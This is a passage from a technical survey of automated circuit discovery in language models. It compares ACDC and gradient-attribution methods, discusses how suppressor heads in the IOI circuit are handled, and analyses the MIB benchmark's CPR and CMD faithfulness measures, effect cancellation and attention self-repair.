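EAP's advantage over ACDC may not extend to larger models or other measures of success. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a later gradient method, at equal circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15%. These figures measure performance, so they do not show which method describes the model better.

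ACDC and gradient methods also select largely different edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ACDC with two gradient methods in models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. ACDC's overlap with either method was about a tenth of the overlap between the two gradient methods, though still 6.6 to 24.5 times the overlap expected by chance. The comparison used only ten prompt pairs because ACDC is slow.

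ACDC's rule for deleting edges has also changed between papers. The original rule tests how much a deletion raises KL. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the new circuit's total KL must stay below the threshold. In *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a third version that removes an edge if the task metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value. Read literally, that version could keep a strong suppressor, because deleting it would push the metric too far above the full model's value. Thresholds and results from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable.

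### How good the reference circuits are

All these recovery scores depend on the hand-made circuits being correct, but the edges in the IOI reference are partly a guess. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in any class that Wang and colleagues had linked to it, and added all connections between these heads and the MLPs. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares only nodes because the manual work identified important components but not the edges between them.

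*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that Wang and colleagues selected the reference circuit's eight Backup Name Movers with a 2% cutoff that they themselves called arbitrary. One of the eight attends to the second mention of the repeated name and writes negatively. Some of the heads that ACDC finds outside the reference could be real contributors that fell below the cutoff, so it is unclear how many of the extra heads in the 443-edge circuit are mistakes.

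The 37-edge reference circuit for the docstring task has a logit difference of −1.6 when run alone, so on average it gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles it and fails in the same way. A nearly perfect recovery score on this task therefore means that ACDC has reproduced a circuit that cannot do what the model does.

The scores pool all edges, which is the larger limitation for suppressors. A method could lose every edge of heads 10.7 and 11.10 and still recover most of the reference, or find both heads and score poorly because of errors elsewhere. The direct evidence about suppressors comes from inspecting individual circuits, and it covers only one task, one model and one sentence template.

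### Later reports on the negative heads

Most later comparisons also do not show whether a method found the suppressors. The three described here pool the head classes in their scores. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask over components, reports better node recovery than ACDC on IOI and worse on Greater-Than. The Edge Pruning paper, whose method learns a mask over edges, reports slightly better results than ACDC on IOI and slightly worse on Greater-Than. *S^3martCirc* (2026) gives the percentage of the original IOI nodes that each method recovers at sizes from 50 to 200 nodes.

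*Beyond Patching* comes closer, because it gives average ranks for some classes of heads. The top ten heads under its spectral method all belong to the hand-made circuit, as do the top ten under EAP-IG. Name Movers have an average rank of 2.3 under the spectral method and 6.3 under EAP-IG, and S-Inhibition heads average 5.8 and 6.8. These two classes contain only seven heads, so at least three heads in each top ten come from other classes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are plausible candidates, but the paper doesn't give their ranks.

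Two papers from 2024 name the negative heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) identifies heads from the activations of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features. The method recovers both 10.7 and 11.10, which the paper presents as a key advantage over ACDC. ACDC also finds both heads when it uses KL with a low enough threshold, so the advantage is narrower than the paper suggests.

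*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a method that splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the network. The method's first iteration on IOI returned all three Name Movers, both negative heads and three of the backup heads. This rediscovery was not fully automatic, because the choice of which token positions to search was partly based on the manual analysis of Wang and colleagues.

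Both papers show that an automated method can find the two suppressors alongside the heads they oppose. Neither result isolates the effect of the sign rule, because both methods score heads differently from ACDC and EAP.

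## Performing the task or matching the model: two standards for a circuit

Finding heads 10.7 and 11.10 makes a search better only if the two heads belong in the circuit. Researchers disagree about whether they do because they want circuits for different purposes. Some want the parts that make a model good at a task, while others want all the parts that affect its output on the task.

### The argument for including suppressors

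Written out in steps, the argument that Hanna and colleagues give for keeping heads that lower performance is:

1. A circuit explains the model's behaviour on a task.
2. That behaviour includes how strongly the model prefers the right answer, as well as which answer it prefers.
3. Suppressors change the strength of that preference.
4. A circuit without the suppressors therefore misdescribes the model.

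Good evidence supports the claim that suppressors change the strength of the preference. Removing both negative heads from the hand-made IOI circuit multiplies the odds of the correct name over the wrong one by about 2.6.

Whether strength counts as behaviour is partly a choice. The negative heads do not usually change GPT-2 small's top prediction on IOI, so a researcher who cares only about accuracy could leave them out. But logit difference measures strength, so a researcher who judges circuits by how closely they match the model's logit difference has already accepted that strength matters.

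The conclusion also assumes that a circuit must be complete as well as match the model's output, a premise missing from the list. In the earlier three-part network, the circuit {B} matches the model's logit difference but omits both the suppressor N and the promoter C that offsets it, so requiring a matching output alone would not exclude it.

### The argument for leaving them out

A researcher might instead ask how GPT-2 small manages to pick out "Mary" at all. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are not part of the answer, since the model would pick out "Mary" more confidently without them. This researcher wants the circuit to explain a capability, not the whole of the model's behaviour, and so rejects the starting point of the argument above. A signed rule suits that aim because it fills a small circuit only with edges that help, and those edges are the natural place to look for someone who wants to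 disable the capability.

Predicting the effect of such an intervention requires knowing which heads suppress the answer as well as those that promote it. Head 10.7 suppresses names that the model is already predicting, so weakening the Name Movers probably makes the head suppress "Mary" less and offset some of the damage.

The capability view also gives no reason to prefer circuits that outperform the model. A circuit needs to perform about as well as the model to show where the capability comes from, but having three times the model's logit difference does not make it a better explanation.

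### One word for two aims

Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid and complementary, but argue that researchers have confused them by calling both "faithfulness". Some researchers use the word for how much a circuit contributes to good performance. Others, including Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues, look for any component with a measurable effect, whether it helps or hurts performance. Some mix the two aims, for example by searching for components with positive or negative effects and then scoring the circuit on performance. A suppressor that such a search correctly finds lowers the circuit's score.

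Their benchmark, MIB, keeps one definition of faithfulness for a single circuit and derives two measures from it. For a circuit C, the full model N and the empty circuit ∅, in which every edge is corrupted,

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

where m is the logit difference. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Reversing the sign of m changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so f does not depend on which answer comes first in the subtraction.

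The faithfulness score f depends on the corrupted prompts. On IOI, MIB replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, so the empty circuit has little preference between the two answers. On the multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompt has a different correct answer, so the empty circuit should prefer the wrong one. If the empty circuit's logit difference is −3 and the model's is +3, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 has f = 0.5 even though it prefers neither answer.

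The two measures cover a range of circuit sizes. With C_k as the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges,

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both areas from faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, using the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

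In a smaller example with four points, suppose that a signed and an absolute ranking of the same scores give these values of f:

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed ranking | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Absolute ranking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The signed ranking's CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.14. The signed ranking has the better CPR and the absolute ranking has the better CMD, which is why MIB pairs each ranking with the measure on which it does better.

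The example also suggests that capping f at 1 would give a measure that fits the capability view better than CPR. With this cap, the signed ranking scores 0.90 and the absolute ranking 0.76. The signed ranking still scores higher because it reaches the model's performance with fewer edges, but exceeding that performance no longer raises its score.

For any single set of circuits, the two measures constrain each other:

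CMD ≥ | 1 − CPR |

CMD, the average distance from 1, is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. A set of circuits with a CPR of 2.5 therefore has a CMD of at least 1.5. A set that matches the model at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

### The weight of each circuit size

The benchmark's ten circuit sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They are very unevenly spaced, so the trapezoidal rule gives them very different weights. The 50% circuit has a weight of 0.40, the full model 0.25 and the 20% circuit 0.20. All circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of about 0.014.

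The scores of random circuits confirm this reading of the procedure. A random selection of edges recovers almost nothing until it includes the whole model, so the curve stays near 0 up to 50% and then rises to 1. The area under this rise is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and random circuits score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD for GPT-2 small.

A low CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough to study. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% on. Its CMD would be about 0.014, better than nearly every score Mueller and colleagues report for IOI in GPT-2 small. In that model, 1% of the edges is already about 320 edges.

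### Scores far above 1

If the aim were to match the model, the ideal CPR would be 1. Yet Nikankin and colleagues report baseline scores of 2.49 for GPT-2 small and 5.62 for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on the public IOI test set. These circuits come from greedy selection using EAP-IG scores. The full model contributes 0.25 to each score, so the other nine circuits must have a weighted average f of about 3.0 for GPT-2 and 7.2 for Gemma-2. By the inequality above, the same circuits would have CMDs of at least 1.49 and 4.62, much worse than those of random circuits.

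Mueller and colleagues report lower CPR scores for EAP-IG on the same two tasks, 1.85 and 3.20. They mostly took the top n edges instead of selecting greedily, which may explain part of the gap. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which derives circuits from the geometry of answer tokens, gives four CPR scores for EAP-IG on IOI, ranging from 0.97 to 1.50. Three are within 0.03 of 1 and have CMDs of 0.01 to 0.03, as expected if both measures used the same absolute ranking. The fourth is 1.50 with a CMD of 0.00, which a single set of circuits could not produce. CPR values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

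These scores show that signed selection finds circuits with much larger logit differences than the model's. Missing suppressors are an obvious possible cause, since the heavily weighted 50% circuit leaves out the most negative edges.

The CMD results give some support to this explanation. For EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, the signed circuits have a CPR of 1.85. The absolute circuits have a CMD of 0.03, so their CPR must be between 0.97 and 1.03. Both sets of circuits come from the same scores and have the same sizes, so the signed circuits' higher CPR depends on the order in which edges are added. Replacing edges that have strongly negative scores with edges that have weaker scores is enough to produce the difference.

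But an edge can have a negative score without belonging to a head like 10.7. Omitting both negative heads would raise f by only about 0.3, so most of the excess probably comes from other edges, as in the ACDC circuits that outperformed the model. The scores also measure the effect of corrupting one edge at a time, while the circuit leaves out half of the network at once. Restoring only the edges of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the signed circuits and measuring how far f falls would be a more direct test, but Mueller and colleagues do not report one.

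### Results of the benchmark

MIB covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and grade-school science questions (ARC). The table gives CPR, then CMD, for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
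| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average for both measures. All the scores in the table use activations from corrupted prompts. When they instead chose edges with mean activations, or with fixed replacement values trained to do as little harm as possible, the circuits were usually worse. They expected this, because the final evaluation also uses corrupted prompts.

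The learned mask comes from uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which trains a value between 0 and 1 for each edge. On IOI, UGS matches the leading methods on CMD but has only about half their CPR. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because UGS trains the mask to preserve the model's output, measured by KL divergence, rather than to find only the edges that help. A CPR of 0.97 is almost perfect for that goal, but CPR ranks UGS below EAP-IG on IOI because UGS matches the model instead of outperforming it.

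For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, ranking edges by the absolute value of their EAP scores gives a CMD of 0.15, far better than random, but ranking them by signed value gives a CPR of 0.26, no better than random. One explanation is that EAP roughly identifies which edges matter but often gets the direction of their effect wrong, which CMD alone would not reveal.

Exact patching measures the effect of each edge without approximation, but it does not always get the best score. It scores very well on GPT-2 but has a CMD of 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

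They write that node-level methods do poorly on both measures, but this is not true of every CPR score. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, a neuron-level version of EAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method, at 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge-level version.

Neither measure tests whether a circuit is complete. Mueller and colleagues consider completeness intractable to measure without knowing the true circuit, so they also trained a small transformer to implement a known version of the IOI circuit. EAP-IG achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 when blending activations and 0.71 when blending inputs, and UGS achieved 0.74. Exact patching achieved only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, although it had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. One small, artificially trained model is a limited basis for comparison, but the results show that good scores on CPR and CMD do not guarantee recovery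 of a known circuit.

### Mixing the two rankings

Nikankin and colleagues observe that ranking by absolute score may select too many negative edges for CMD. The circuit then performs worse than the model, particularly at small sizes, where the promoters that would offset those edges have not yet entered. Their remedy is the positive-negative ratio (PNR), which reserves part of the circuit for promoting edges. For a circuit of k edges and a ratio r between 0 and 1:

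1. Take the r × k edges with the highest positive scores, rounding up.
2. Fill the remaining places with the highest absolute scores among the edges that are left, whatever their sign.

With k = 10 and r = 0.6, the six strongest promoters enter first, leaving at most four places for strong suppressors. If a plain top-n selection by absolute score already includes six promoters, it stays the same.

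On validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, PNR alone reduced CMD from 0.0411 to 0.0221. Results on the other tasks were mixed. The table compares PNR with bootstrapping, which removes edges whose scores are unstable across resamples of the data.

| Validation data | CMD, greedy | CMD, PNR | CMD, bootstrapping | CPR, greedy | CPR, bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
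| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

PNR improves CMD in three of the six cases and worsens it in the other three. Bootstrapping improves CPR in all six but worsens CMD in four, in one case by a factor of 11. Unstable edges may each add little to performance but together help keep the circuit's output close to the model's.

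For their final comparison on CMD, Nikankin and colleagues combined PNR with integer linear programming (ILP), which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score instead of adding edges greedily. They tuned the ratio separately for each model and task. On the test set, this reduced CMD for GPT-2 on IOI by only 0.0014, from 0.0308 to 0.0294, which is about a seventh of the difference between the baseline's validation and test scores. CMD improved slightly in three other cases and worsened in two, both for Gemma-2.

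PNR probably contributed little to the combination. On the validation data, ILP with PNR has exactly the same CMD as ILP alone in four of the six cases, including GPT-2 on IOI. PNR helps in the other two, IOI and MCQA in Gemma-2. ILP's own contribution was also modest. Its circuits had much higher total scores than those found by greedy selection but were not much more faithful, which Nikankin and colleagues attribute to errors in the edge scores.

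### Other entries in the shared task

Nikankin and colleagues' method was one of several entries in a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from several methods. Their best entry averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG scores.

Mask values carry no sign, so one must be recovered before averaging. The proposed options were to reuse the sign from EAP-IG, or to take the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask value and treat edges with a positive gradient as useful. If the metric is KL divergence, which was suggested as a possibility, a positive gradient means that including more of the edge moves the circuit away from the model, so the sign would have to be reversed. The reversed sign would still not separate promoters from suppressors,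 because a suppressor that brings the circuit closer to the model would count as useful.

On the private test set, their average CPR over three model-task pairs was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, while the average CMD was 0.03 for both. They tuned the mask to minimise CMD minus CPR. CPR varies by whole units, while CMD varies by hundredths among good methods, so this objective mostly rewards CPR.

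*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the entries and concludes that there was no clear winner. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR results. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD results, although their CMD of 0.45 for MCQA in Llama-3.1 was worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, but was close to random on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CPR of 0.35 and a CMD of 0.57.

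Some of the apparent gains come from comparing different test sets. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but the baseline scores match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Nikankin and colleagues appear to improve EAP-IG's CPR from 1.85 to 1.89, but EAP-IG had already scored 1.89 on the private test. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they could not exactly reproduce the public baselines.

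### Does CMD penalise finding suppressors?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that CMD is flawed because it penalizes a method for correctly identifying a strong suppressor. Such a method gives the suppressor a high absolute score, so the suppressor enters the circuit early, lowers f and raises CMD. The paper reports CPR in the main text and CMD only in an appendix.

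A toy network shows how this can happen. It has six promoters that each add 1 to the logit difference and one suppressor that subtracts 3. The full model's logit difference is therefore 3, and the empty circuit's is 0. Suppose a method scores all seven edges perfectly. The table shows f as the circuit grows under three ways of ordering the edges.

| Edges in circuit | By absolute score | By signed score | Suppressor added sixth |
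|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CMD | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The absolute ranking has by far the worst CMD, as Edin and colleagues would predict. But the scores are equally correct in all three columns, and the order with the lowest CMD adds the suppressor before the last promoter, so most of the increase in CMD comes from adding edges by magnitude. PNR would remove part of this increase. With a ratio of 0.9, a three-edge circuit would contain three promoters and match the model.

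CMD has a different fault. Mueller and colleagues intend it to favour methods that find any component with a strong effect, but a method can do well by choosing promoters whose effects add up to the right total. Three promoters alone match the model, and the benchmark sets only an upper limit on the number of edges at each size. A participant who submitted the same three promoters for every limit from three to six edges would get a CMD of about 0.21, the lowest of all, without finding the suppressor. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines a related problem, whether a score can rank the worse of two circuits of the same size higher.

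GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, changes EAP's gradients to account for components that compensate for one another. Averaged over 11 model-task pairs, GIM has a CPR of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG, and both have a CMD of 0.07. These results do not show that finding suppressors leads to a high CMD in practice. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive from negative effects, an advantage that does not affect an absolute ranking.

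If CMD penalized correct detection, GIM's CMD should worsen where its CPR improves most. The largest CPR gain is for MCQA in Qwen-2.5, from 1.16 to 2.47, and CMD rises slightly there, from 0.08 to 0.10. But for MCQA in Gemma-2, which has the next largest CPR gain, CMD falls from 0.06 to 0.03. This test is limited because more accurate signs need not change the absolute scores, and a penalty confined to small circuits would hardly affect CMD.

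Later papers use different measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which tests a modified gradient on Llama-3.1 models, reports CMD. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) replaces CPR with a ratio of absolute values to count beneficial and detrimental effects alike. But the absolute value is applied to the circuit's total effect, after promoting and suppressive effects inside the circuit have cancelled. In the toy network, a circuit containing only the suppressor would score 1, the same as the full model.

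### Averages over prompts

A circuit with f = 1 can differ from the model on every prompt. This can happen when the circuit lacks an edge like the earlier one, which always raises the name that comes first in the sentence. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 when the first name is correct and 2 when the second is, with equal numbers of each. A circuit missing only this edge has a logit difference of 3 on both kinds of prompt. This equals the model's average, so f = 1 if the empty circuit's logit difference is 0.

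| Prompts | Model | Circuit | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name correct | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Second name correct | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Average logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

If a researcher averages the logit differences before computing f, the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, even though it undershoots on half of the prompts and overshoots on the other half, where the missing edge is a suppressor. Computing f for each prompt and then averaging gives 1.125, which still obscures most of the disagreement. The average per-prompt distance of f from 1 is 0.375.

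The hand-made IOI circuit has this problem. Its average recovery of the logit difference is reasonable, but recovery is close to 100% on few individual prompts, and it is systematically higher for one order of names than for the other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who searched for and found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model.

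A version of CMD that measured the distance from 1 on each prompt before averaging would count these errors, but f would take extreme values on prompts where the model has almost no preference. KL divergence is never negative on any prompt, so an overshoot on one prompt cannot cancel an undershoot on another.

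## When effects cancel or interact, so that single-edge scores mislead

Averaging over prompts can hide an edge whose effect changes sign from one prompt to the next. Effects can also cancel inside the network on a single prompt. The affected component's score is then already near zero, so signed and absolute rules treat it alike.

### A component whose effects cancel

Suppose a component v gets its information from an earlier component u and passes it to a promoter P and an equally strong suppressor N. A separate part of the network, B, adds 3 to the logit difference:

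M = B + P − N, where P = v, N = v and v = u

On the clean prompt, u is 1, so P and N are both 1 and M is 3. On the corrupted prompt, u is 0, so P and N are both 0 and M is still 3. Corrupting all of v's outputs therefore leaves M unchanged, and v scores 0 as a node. Its KL score is also 0 if P and N act on the same tokens. If P instead raised the logit of "Mary" and N raised the logit of "John", their effects on the logit difference would still cancel, but the KL score would not be 0, because raising both logits lowers the probability of other tokens.

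As in the earlier toy network, edge scores show some of the effects that cancel in the node score. The edge from v to P scores +1 and the edge from v to N scores −1. But this works only where the opposing effects travel along different edges. The edge from u to v carries both effects, so it scores 0, as does any edge further upstream that acts only through v.

ACDC gives a surprising result on the five edges of this network that don't involve B:

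| Rule | Edges kept | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logit difference, τ = 0.5 | u→v, v→P, P→output | 4 |
| Absolute change, τ = 0.5 | v→P, v→N, P→output, N→output | 3 |
| KL divergence, τ = 0.01 | v→P, v→N, P→output, N→output | 3 |

Only the signed rule traces the computation back to u. It deletes N's edge to the output early, after which corrupting u→v lowers the logit difference by 1. The other two rules keep N, so u→v still has no effect when ACDC tests it. The circuits they produce match the model's logit difference, even though P and N receive only corrupted information.

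A finer graph helps if the opposing effects use different inputs of the same head, such as its query and its value, but not if the receiving component reads two opposing features from one activation. The effects also don't have to cancel exactly. If N were 90% as strong as P, u→v would score +0.1, still below the threshold.

The S-Inhibition heads may be a real case of cancellation in IOI, since they could help both the Name Movers and the negative heads attend to "Mary". Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that EAP misses some of these heads when it removes about 94% of the edges. They attribute this to the low importance of each head by itself and do not test for cancellation. In *Beyond Patching*, however, the S-Inhibition heads rank near the top when each head is scored by the sum of its edges' absolute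 EAP-IG scores. The two results use different estimators, but a head with many moderate edges of both signs could rank high by that sum and low when edges are ranked individually.

### The faithfulness assumption in causal discovery

Causal discovery is a field of statistics that infers cause and effect from patterns of dependence in data. Many of its methods assume causal faithfulness, which means that any independence between two variables, possibly after conditioning on others, follows from the structure of the causal graph. This assumption rules out independence that arises only because effects along different paths cancel exactly.

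For example, let X affect Y directly with strength a, and also through Z, with strength b from X to Z and c from Z to Y. In a linear model the total effect is a + bc. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1, the two effects cancel, so X and Y are uncorrelated. Assuming faithfulness would lead to the false conclusion that X has no direct effect on Y.

Cancellation is harder to dismiss in circuits than in cases where coefficients vary freely and so are very unlikely to match precisely enough to cancel exactly. A selection rule with a threshold fails even when effects nearly cancel, and a circuit's coefficients do not vary freely, because training sets them together. A copy-suppressing head, for example, suppresses whatever the earlier heads promote, and so offsets much of their effect.

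Circuit researchers know the graph and can intervene on it, but an intervention on v alone still measures the sum of the effects along its two paths. To see that each path has an effect, they have to hold one path fixed or patch one edge at a time.

Circuit faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which is different from causal faithfulness. A violation of causal faithfulness can even make circuit faithfulness easier to achieve. In the example above, a circuit containing only B has the same logit difference as the model because the effects of everything it leaves out cancel.

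### Effects that depend on what else is missing

Two components interact when removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing a + effect of removing b)

Removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 together from the hand-made IOI circuit raises the logit difference by 0.97, but the effects of removing each alone add up to only 0.20. The other 0.77, about four-fifths of the pair's effect, comes from their interaction and doesn't appear in the separate scores.

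Suppressors also interact with the promoters they oppose. If two promoters each add 2 to the logit difference and a suppressor subtracts half of whatever they add, the total is 2. Removing one promoter takes away 2 directly but also weakens the suppressor by 1, so the logit difference falls by only 1. The suppressor's effect score is −2 with both promoters present, −1 with one removed and 0 with both removed.

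These scores depend on the order of deletion. If an edge supplies one promoter with all its information, the edge's score is +1 while the suppressor is in place and +2 after a signed rule deletes the suppressor. Removing suppressors can therefore make the remaining promoters look more important than they are in the full model.

Backup heads also hide the importance of promoters, because they write more strongly when the main heads are missing. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three Name Movers in IOI lowered the logit difference by only about 5%. Path patching the same heads had a large effect because it froze the other heads, so the backups could not respond.

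Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Part of it comes from weaker suppression. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to copy suppression. Edin and colleagues list two other sources from earlier studies: a group of MLP neurons that normally erase information, and layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so that removing one component amplifies the rest.

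Measuring every interaction directly is impractical. The roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small form about 512 million pairs, and redundancy can involve more than two components.

### OR gates

In the extreme case of redundancy, either of two inputs is enough to produce the full effect. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer to test this case, with one layer, two heads and an MLP that computes

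output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if either head or both give 1, and 0 if neither does. This is the logical OR of the two inputs. The single test prompt makes both heads give 1, and a deleted edge carries zero.

ACDC found one of the two inputs. It removes the first edge because the output stays at 1 without it, then keeps the second because deleting that too would lower the output to 0. HISP, which ranks components by gradient, found neither because the output is flat around x = y = 1. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, found one input along with several unnecessary nodes.

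Neither lowering ACDC's threshold nor using an absolute rule would help here, since the first deletion has no effect. Patching in the opposite direction would help, because restoring either input in a fully corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. But this method would miss both inputs if the output needed them together, since restoring only one would do nothing. In that case, corrupting either input in the clean run would reveal its effect.

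EAP-IG can also find both inputs if they change together as the prompt moves from corrupted to clean. If x and y both rise evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. With many steps, each input scores about 0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 1. Plain EAP scores both inputs 0 because it takes its gradient at the clean prompt, where the slope is 0.

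Conmy and colleagues say that this toy problem has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which would matter in real language models. On their induction task, ACDC did better when it tested each layer's heads in increasing order of index. Redundant heads would make the results depend on the order of testing, although Conmy and colleagues do not identify any.

### Self-repair inside a single head

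Edin and colleagues found a source of redundancy in the attention calculation. A head computes a score for each position in the text, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions.

Suppose the attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes the score for the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the two scores act as the inputs of an OR gate.

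Gradients miss the effect too. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j and gⱼ the change in the model's output per unit of that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term compares position j with another position, because raising one score takes weight away from the others. With attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and g values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. EAP uses this gradient to score edges that affect where a head attends, so those edge scores can be far too small. Edges into the head's value input do not pass through the softmax, so they do not have this problem.

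The formula also shows that an edge can score as suppressive even when it directs attention to useful information. Suppose two positions have equal weights and g values of 1 and 2. Both positions help, but the gradient for the first is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.25, because attending more to it means attending less to the second, which helps more. The score is correct for that intervention, but it does not mean that the information itself works against the answer.

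Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in real models, starting from the 1% of attention weights with the largest estimated importance. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the g values of all such positions were nearly equal. They found cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

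These counts show that the mechanism is common, but they do not measure how much it distorts circuits. The search selected cases where the theory predicts self-repair, and the cutoffs are arbitrary. The inputs included reviews and encyclopedia passages, and many were hundreds of tokens long, so they had more chances to repeat information than a short IOI sentence does.

### Gradients that allow for interactions

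GIM, the method that Edin and colleagues propose, keeps EAP's two forward passes and its final dot product for each edge. It makes three changes to the backward pass, which runs from the model's output to its input:

1. At each attention softmax, recompute the weights with all attention scores divided by 2, which makes the weights more even, and use these weights for the gradient.
2. At each layer normalization, treat the factor that rescales the stream as a constant, so that removing one component does not appear to amplify the others.
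3. Divide the gradient by 2 wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. This happens when a head multiplies queries by keys or attention weights by values, and in MLPs that use one signal to gate another.

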